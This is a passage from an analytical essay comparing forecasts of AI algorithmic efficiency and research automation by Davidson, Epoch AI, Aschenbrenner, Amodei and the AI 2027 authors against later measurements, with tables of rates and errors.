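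Crox did not test the two corrections separately. If algorithms caused the same share of the change as in the simple extrapolation, they account for nearly three of the five years. That is within the two to five years Davidson had predicted for an assumption of faster software progress. His large error in the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would therefore have caused a fairly small error in the date.

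Crox's starting point of 2040 is earlier than the dates in Davidson's summary. Davidson's median simulation reached full automation in 2043, and his best-guess inputs gave 2044. The difference may be partly because AI can make up for less training by spending longer on each problem. Davidson estimated that allowing for this would make his best guess about five years earlier, roughly 2039.

Crox's second change had a larger effect than the first. He estimated that the best AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work of AI research, measured by economic value. Davidson had thought that going from 1% to 100% would take about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from those 2024 systems, Crox calculated a requirement of 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, 5,000 times lower than Davidson's.

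| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's trends only | Late 2034 |
| Estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Epoch AI's trends account for about five years of the eleven-year change if they are added first, but only about three if they are added second. Algorithms account for roughly half of that, or two to three years. The rest of the change comes mainly from the belief that AI was already much closer to automating research, and also from physical compute.

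In Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model, Epoch AI's numbers alone moved the date only to late 2034, not to 2030 as Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten. Crox did settle on about 2030 after considering several scenarios, but that date also depended on his estimate of current automation, which he called hard to base on evidence. He supported the estimate with tests of AI systems on research tasks and interviews with researchers, but an estimate of 0.25% or 15% would have changed the date substantially.

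The second change depends less on algorithmic progress than it might seem to. Crox estimated the effective compute of Llama 3.1-405B by assuming that algorithms had improved 3x a year since 2022. At 1.3x a year, his estimate would have been about eight times lower. But he measured the requirement for full automation upwards from current systems, so the requirement would have fallen too. The gap between the two would have stayed about the same, and only the speed of closing it would have changed.

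### Newer data or better judgement?

Epoch AI's typical rate of 1.8x a year was still below Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 2.7x, but just inside their 95% interval. Davidson's 1.28x was well outside it. Over three years, Davidson's rate gives a gain of 2.1x, Epoch AI's gives 6x and the measured rate gives 20x.

Most of Epoch AI's advantage over Davidson came from its starting figure, which it took from a newer vision study. That study accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the two models. Epoch AI reduced the measured rate for vision by about a third to allow for harder tasks. Cotra had made the same kind of adjustment but roughly halved her rate. If Epoch AI had applied its own reduction to the 16-month halving time that Cotra started from, it would have got about 1.4x a year, not much faster than Davidson's rate.

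Davidson had access to the same data, however. Erdil and Besiroglu had published their study by the time he circulated his draft in January 2023, and both gave him feedback on the draft. When he announced it, he mentioned a recent Epoch AI estimate that efficiency in image classification doubled about every ten months, and said that language models were, if anything, improving faster. But he kept the 2.5-year assumption out of caution. Unlike Cotra in 2020 or the tournament forecasters in mid-2022, he can't be excused by a lack of evidence.

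The Direct Approach therefore improved its forecast by replacing the old rate when a better measurement appeared. Its adjustment for transformative tasks made the forecast worse, at least when scored against language models. Without that adjustment, the final version would have used 2.5x a year, close to the later estimate.

The poll that Epoch AI used until July 2023 had a central baseline of 0.55 OOM a year, or 3.5x, which the adjustment reduced to 2.3x. That is closer to the later estimates than the 1.8x from vision data, so data was not clearly a better guide than judgement. But the people polled worked where the vision study was produced, so their guesses were hardly independent of it. They may also have had language models in mind, for which no comparable measurement yet existed.

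A rough calculation from the appendix gives an 80% range of 0.2 to 0.7 OOM a year (1.6x to 5x) for the first version's adjusted rate, and 3x is well within that range. Davidson also varied the inputs to his simulations, but his central rate was so low that 3x a year from human research alone would have been an extreme outcome.

### The forecaster and the yardstick

Epoch AI was involved in almost every step of this comparison. Its staff programmed Davidson's model, built the Direct Approach and produced the vision study behind it. They then published the trends that Crox used to check the forecasts. Tamay Besiroglu, for example, co-wrote the vision study, the Direct Approach framework and the 2024 language-model study.

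The vision study and the language-model study used the same basic method. If that method overstates progress, it inflates both the forecast and the measurement, and the two will still agree. The similarity between 2.5x for vision and about 3x for language is therefore weaker support for the Direct Approach than it would be if the methods were unrelated.

Outside evidence for a similar rate is weak. Amodei's 4x a year was a rough guess. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a separate estimate of about 3x, which is based on prices for openly available models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. It therefore reflects the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it.

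Choosing a different period or quantity could also change the result. The data behind the 2.7x rate end in 2023, before most of the period that the two models were meant to predict. For 2023 to 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates catch-up progress at 16x a year or more. Both models failed badly by that measure, but it is the wrong test for them because they were about the compute needed for a capability that no AI yet had.

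Gains from algorithms may also depend on the amount of physical compute. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, attributes less than 10% of the total efficiency gain to innovations that save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If that is right, part of Davidson's error about algorithms followed from his error about compute. He expected training runs to grow about half as fast as they did, and smaller runs would have gained less from the same innovations.

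The evidence against Davidson's forecast for physical compute is firmer, because analysts can measure chips and training time more directly than algorithmic efficiency. Crox allowed for doubts about the algorithmic trend in a conservative scenario, which used algorithmic gains of 1.5x a year and reached full automation in the mid-2030s. That scenario also included slower hardware growth and a longer path to full automation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms.

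Only a very large correction to the measurements would reverse the ranking of the two models. Whitfill's largest possible correction would reduce the measured efficiency gain to 1.1x a year. Davidson's forecast of 1.28x would then have been slightly too high, and Epoch AI's 1.8x would have been further off.

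## Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025

By 2024 forecasters could start from Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models, an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, instead of relying on image classifiers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both gave somewhat higher rates. The scenario *AI 2027* added a forecast of how much AI itself would speed up research.

### Aschenbrenner's straight line

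In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner forecast that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or 3.2x, a year in the four years after GPT-4. His best guess was a total gain of 2 OOMs, or 100x, by the end of 2027, with a range of 1 to 3 OOMs. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a 100x gain would make it possible to train an equivalent model on the same chips in about 22 hours.

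Aschenbrenner's forecast gives a level, a date and a range, so it will be possible to score it. The range equals 1.8x to 5.6x a year, but he gave no probability that the true figure would fall inside it.

He counted only gains that produce a better base model, meaning one that has only been pre-trained. He put post-training, step-by-step reasoning and tool use in a separate category, "unhobbling", because these changes help a model use abilities it already has.

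Aschenbrenner took his rate from the studies of image classifiers and language models described earlier, and rounded both up. Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate was 0.40 OOM a year, and Ho and colleagues' was 0.43, or about 2.7x a year. The rounding makes little difference over one year, but over four years 2.7x a year gives a 53-fold gain, about half the 100-fold gain he forecast.

His choice of starting date has the opposite effect. In a footnote, he mentions that GPT-4 reportedly finished pre-training in 2022 and uses this to lower his estimate of the gain between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but he does not adjust the forecast to match. At least five years separate the end of GPT-4's pre-training from the end of 2027. Over five years, 2.7x a year gives a 143-fold gain, so the forecast of 100x would be slightly too low.

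Aschenbrenner also used prices as evidence of progress. OpenAI charged about the same for GPT-4 at its release as it had for GPT-3. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a model trained with 100 times more effective compute should have about 10 times more parameters and so cost about 10 times more to run. Because the price had not risen, he reasoned that better algorithms must have supplied roughly half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. He called this calculation naive, and it assumes that OpenAI earned similar margins on the two models.

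In another price comparison, Aschenbrenner estimated a much larger gain, with the cost of getting about half the questions right on the MATH benchmark falling nearly 1,000-fold in less than two years. The estimate combines a 20-fold fall from Google's Minerva to GPT-4 with a 30-fold fall from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, though these multiply to only 600-fold. Minerva was expensive partly because it answered each question 64 times and took the most common answer. Aschenbrenner warned that savings in running a model may not carry over to training, and he kept his forecast at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year.

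He expected the trend to continue because companies were investing more in research even as improvements became harder to find. His main uncertainty was a shortage of internet text, which could stall progress or lead researchers to much more efficient ways of learning.

The table compares his 100-fold forecast with the gain that several later estimates would produce over four years.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Gain over four years | Error in the 100x forecast |
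|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core learning methods only | 1.3x | 2.9x | 35 times too high |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7x | 53x | 1.9 times too high |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | 6x | 1,300x | 13 times too low |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | 10x | 10,000x | 100 times too low |

The largest errors come from estimates that cover different gains. Byrnes excluded gains from better data, which Aschenbrenner included. Epoch AI's best guess includes gains from post-training, and the 6x rate includes some of them, but Aschenbrenner counted them separately as unhobbling. He thought unhobbling had contributed at least roughly as much as algorithmic efficiency, though he found it hard to measure on the same scale. If it added 0.5 OOM a year, his total for algorithms would be 1 OOM (10x) a year, matching Epoch AI's best guess.

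His rate is therefore compatible with most of the evidence so far. This is only a modest success, because he copied the rate from measurements of earlier years and the most relevant new estimate, 6x, has a range of 1x to 50x. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the forecast "on track", but it relies on an audit from June 2025 and so adds no new measurement.

According to the scorecard, Aschenbrenner got one related prediction wrong. He expected companies to keep their best algorithms secret and openly available models to fall behind, but in mid-2026 the leading Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the frontier. Secrecy slowed other developers less than he expected, although some of the Chinese developers may have distilled the leaders' models.

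Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in the subject. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched the essay alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A forecast of rapid progress could help such a fund attract investors. But readers can check his rate against the published studies, and the rounding raised it only slightly.

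### Amodei's guess about the present

In January 2025 Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that algorithmic progress had probably sped up since 2020, when his team at OpenAI published an estimate of 1.68x a year. He guessed that "the number today is maybe ~4x/year". That guess describes the rate at the time and has no end date or range, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

The two figures alone don't show that progress accelerated. The first is Hernandez and Brown's rate for image classifiers up to 2019, and Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated a rate of 2.5x for much the same field. The second is an executive's impression of progress in language models.

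Amodei described improvements as "compute multipliers". He wrote that every leading company regularly finds small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes medium-sized ones of about 2x, and very occasionally one of about 10x. Two medium-sized multipliers, or seven or eight small ones, would be enough for a 4x gain in a year.

It is unclear which gains he included. His examples range from changes to a network's design to running a model more efficiently on its chips, and he wrote that new hardware has the same effect. He also noted that the 2020 figure left out efficiency and hardware, so his 4x may include them. Epoch AI estimates that the compute a dollar buys grows about 35% a year. Removing that growth from 4x leaves about 3x, which matches Epoch AI's rate for algorithms. Also removing the gains from fuller use of each chip would bring the figure below 3x.

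*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tests Amodei's guess of 4x a year by extending it back seven years. At that rate, training would have become about 16,000 times more efficient, which Byrnes finds impossible to believe. Some commenters replied that Amodei meant only the current rate. Byrnes thinks that reading is too generous and that Amodei must believe in a gain of at least 3,000x. However, Amodei wrote that progress had sped up. If the rate had risen steadily from 1.68x to 4x over the seven years, the total gain would be about 800x.

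Amodei used his guess of 4x a year to argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek had not made an exceptional breakthrough with DeepSeek-V3. At that rate, he expected a model to cost three to four times less to train than American models from about a year earlier. He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as another factor of two, so a training cost eight times lower would be on trend.

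Elsewhere in the essay he compared DeepSeek-V3 with American models only seven to ten months older. The expected saving depends on that gap as well as on the yearly rate:

| Yearly factor | Expected saving after 12 months | Expected saving after 7 to 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68x | 3.4x | 2.7x to 3.1x |
| 2.7x | 5.4x | 3.6x to 4.6x |
| 4x | 8x | 4.5x to 6.3x |

All the figures include Amodei's factor of two for quality. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million, and Amodei said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, DeepSeek's saving was fivefold. That is on trend or slightly behind if the trend is 4x a year, but clearly ahead if it is 1.68x. The comparison can't show which rate is right, because Amodei had to assume a rate to decide what saving was normal.

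His other example was the price of using a model, not the compute needed to train one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use, so the price fell by a factor of 6.3 a year.

Amodei had reasons to prefer a high rate. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he was arguing for strict controls on chip exports to China. A high rate made DeepSeek's low costs seem ordinary and weakened the argument that the controls had failed. But he had access to Anthropic's unpublished results, so he may have known more about current progress than outside researchers did.

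### *AI 2027* and AI that speeds up research

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI might develop through 2027. Kokotajlo, who founded the project after leaving OpenAI, wrote the scenario with several colleagues. One of them, Scott Alexander, told readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. A somewhat slower outcome would therefore not surprise the authors.

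In the scenario, uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software) reaches 1.9x by the end of 2026. At that level, a company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in 1.9 years without AI's help.

An uplift figure implies a rate of efficiency growth only when combined with the rate that researchers would achieve on their own. If that baseline were 3x a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, an uplift of 1.9x would raise efficiency growth to 3<sup>1.9</sup>, or about 8x a year. An uplift of 1.3x would give about 4x. A forecaster who overestimated uplift could still predict efficiency growth correctly by underestimating the baseline.

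AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the group's own scenario with events and estimated that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. That overall score is weak evidence about algorithms because it combines computing power, company revenue, valuations and benchmark results. The review also reported that uplift, the part that most directly concerns software research, was behind pace.

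The grade for uplift was only 17%. After the blog Second Thoughts highlighted this number in a post, Kokotajlo explained in the comments that uplift had risen about as steeply as expected, but from a lower starting point. Suppose the scenario had uplift growing from 1.2x to 1.4x in a year, but it actually grew from 1x to 1.2x. The increases are equal, but uplift ends the year at the scenario's starting value, so a grader using the original timeline would record no progress.

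The AI Futures Project had set the starting value too high, partly because an important study had not yet appeared. In that study, a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The AI Futures Project (2026) later estimated that uplift in late 2025 was at about the level it had originally assumed for early 2025.

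Another author, Eli Lifland, explained the 17% differently, saying that progress had been 17% slower than predicted. This is hard to reconcile with the grading method, in which a score of 0.5 means half the predicted pace. The grade is good evidence that uplift was lower than the scenario predicted, but poor evidence of how fast it was growing.

When the AI Futures Project revised its grading in August 2026, it put overall progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Uplift still lagged well behind the other measures, again partly because of the lower starting point. The project also began to estimate uplift separately for publicly available AI and for the models companies use internally. It had previously compared a single estimate with both of the scenario's predictions.

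They drew on several estimates of uplift, most of which cover only coding:

| Source of the estimate | Work covered | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR study | Coding | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| Survey of heavy users at Anthropic, September 2025 | Coding | 1.25x |
| Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | Coding | 4x |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | All AI research labour | 1.7x |
| Kokotajlo's median, August 2026 | Coding | 2x |

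The surveys probably overstate the effect, because employees may misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR thought its own result was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it.

Research speeds up by less than coding does, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them. If coding took half of a project's time and AI doubled its speed without affecting the rest, the project would go a third faster. For the same project to go 1.9 times as fast, AI would have to make coding about 19 times as fast. AI can also help with other research tasks, so the coding speedup needed may be much lower.

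The scenario's 1.9x is forecast for the end of December 2026, and Kokotajlo's figures suggest there is still some chance of reaching it. He estimated that the amount by which coding uplift exceeds 1x was doubling every five months. If that rate continued from August, coding uplift would be about 2.9x at the end of the year, but it is unclear how much that would speed up overall research.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the group's earlier model for *AI 2027* had predicted. A significant part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

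The project campaigns for policies to slow frontier AI development, and a forecast of rapid progress makes those policies seem more urgent. Its forecasters also had an interest in grading their own work generously, but they published a very low score for uplift, which Kokotajlo considered harsh.

### Has the direction of error changed?

The table compares Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's rates with two of the earlier forecasts. Each entry is the forecast rate minus a measured rate, in OOM per year, so a negative number means the forecast rate was too low.

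| Forecast or guess | Rate, OOM a year | Compared with 2.7x a year | Compared with 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 0.11 | −0.32 | −0.67 |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach, final version in 2023 | 0.27 | −0.16 | −0.51 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 0.50 | +0.07 | −0.28 |
| Amodei, 2025 | 0.60 | +0.17 | −0.18 |

The later rates are slightly too fast if efficiency grew 2.7x a year, but too slow if it grew 6x. Neither measurement is an ideal test, because the first ends before most of the period Aschenbrenner was forecasting and the second has a range wide enough to include every rate in the table. Amodei's guess may also include hardware, in which case his rate without it would be about 0.47 OOM a year.

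Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's forecasts would be far too low judged by catch-up measurements and far too high judged by Whitfill's largest possible correction. The available evidence therefore doesn't establish that they consistently erred in either direction. Their errors were smaller than Cotra's on both central measurements, mainly because they had better estimates to start from.

Progress at the frontier is especially uncertain. The AI Futures Project estimated in February 2026 that no leading company had run a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The project stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. If the estimate is right, much of the improvement in the best models since GPT-4.5 must have come from better algorithms, better data and more computation per answer.

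*AI 2027* clearly overestimated uplift, judging by its authors' later estimates. This does not show that it also overestimated algorithmic efficiency, because nobody has measured how much of the recent growth in efficiency came from AI's help. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project doubted that a single number for training compute could still determine a model's capability.

Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027, when it will be easier to test. He cited estimates that GPT-4 took between 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. A 100-fold gain would let a developer match GPT-4's base model with 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. To confirm this, a company would have to publish a base model's scores and training compute, and show that it had not distilled a larger model. Even then, the result would apply to models at GPT-4's level and might not hold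 for the much larger training runs of 2027.
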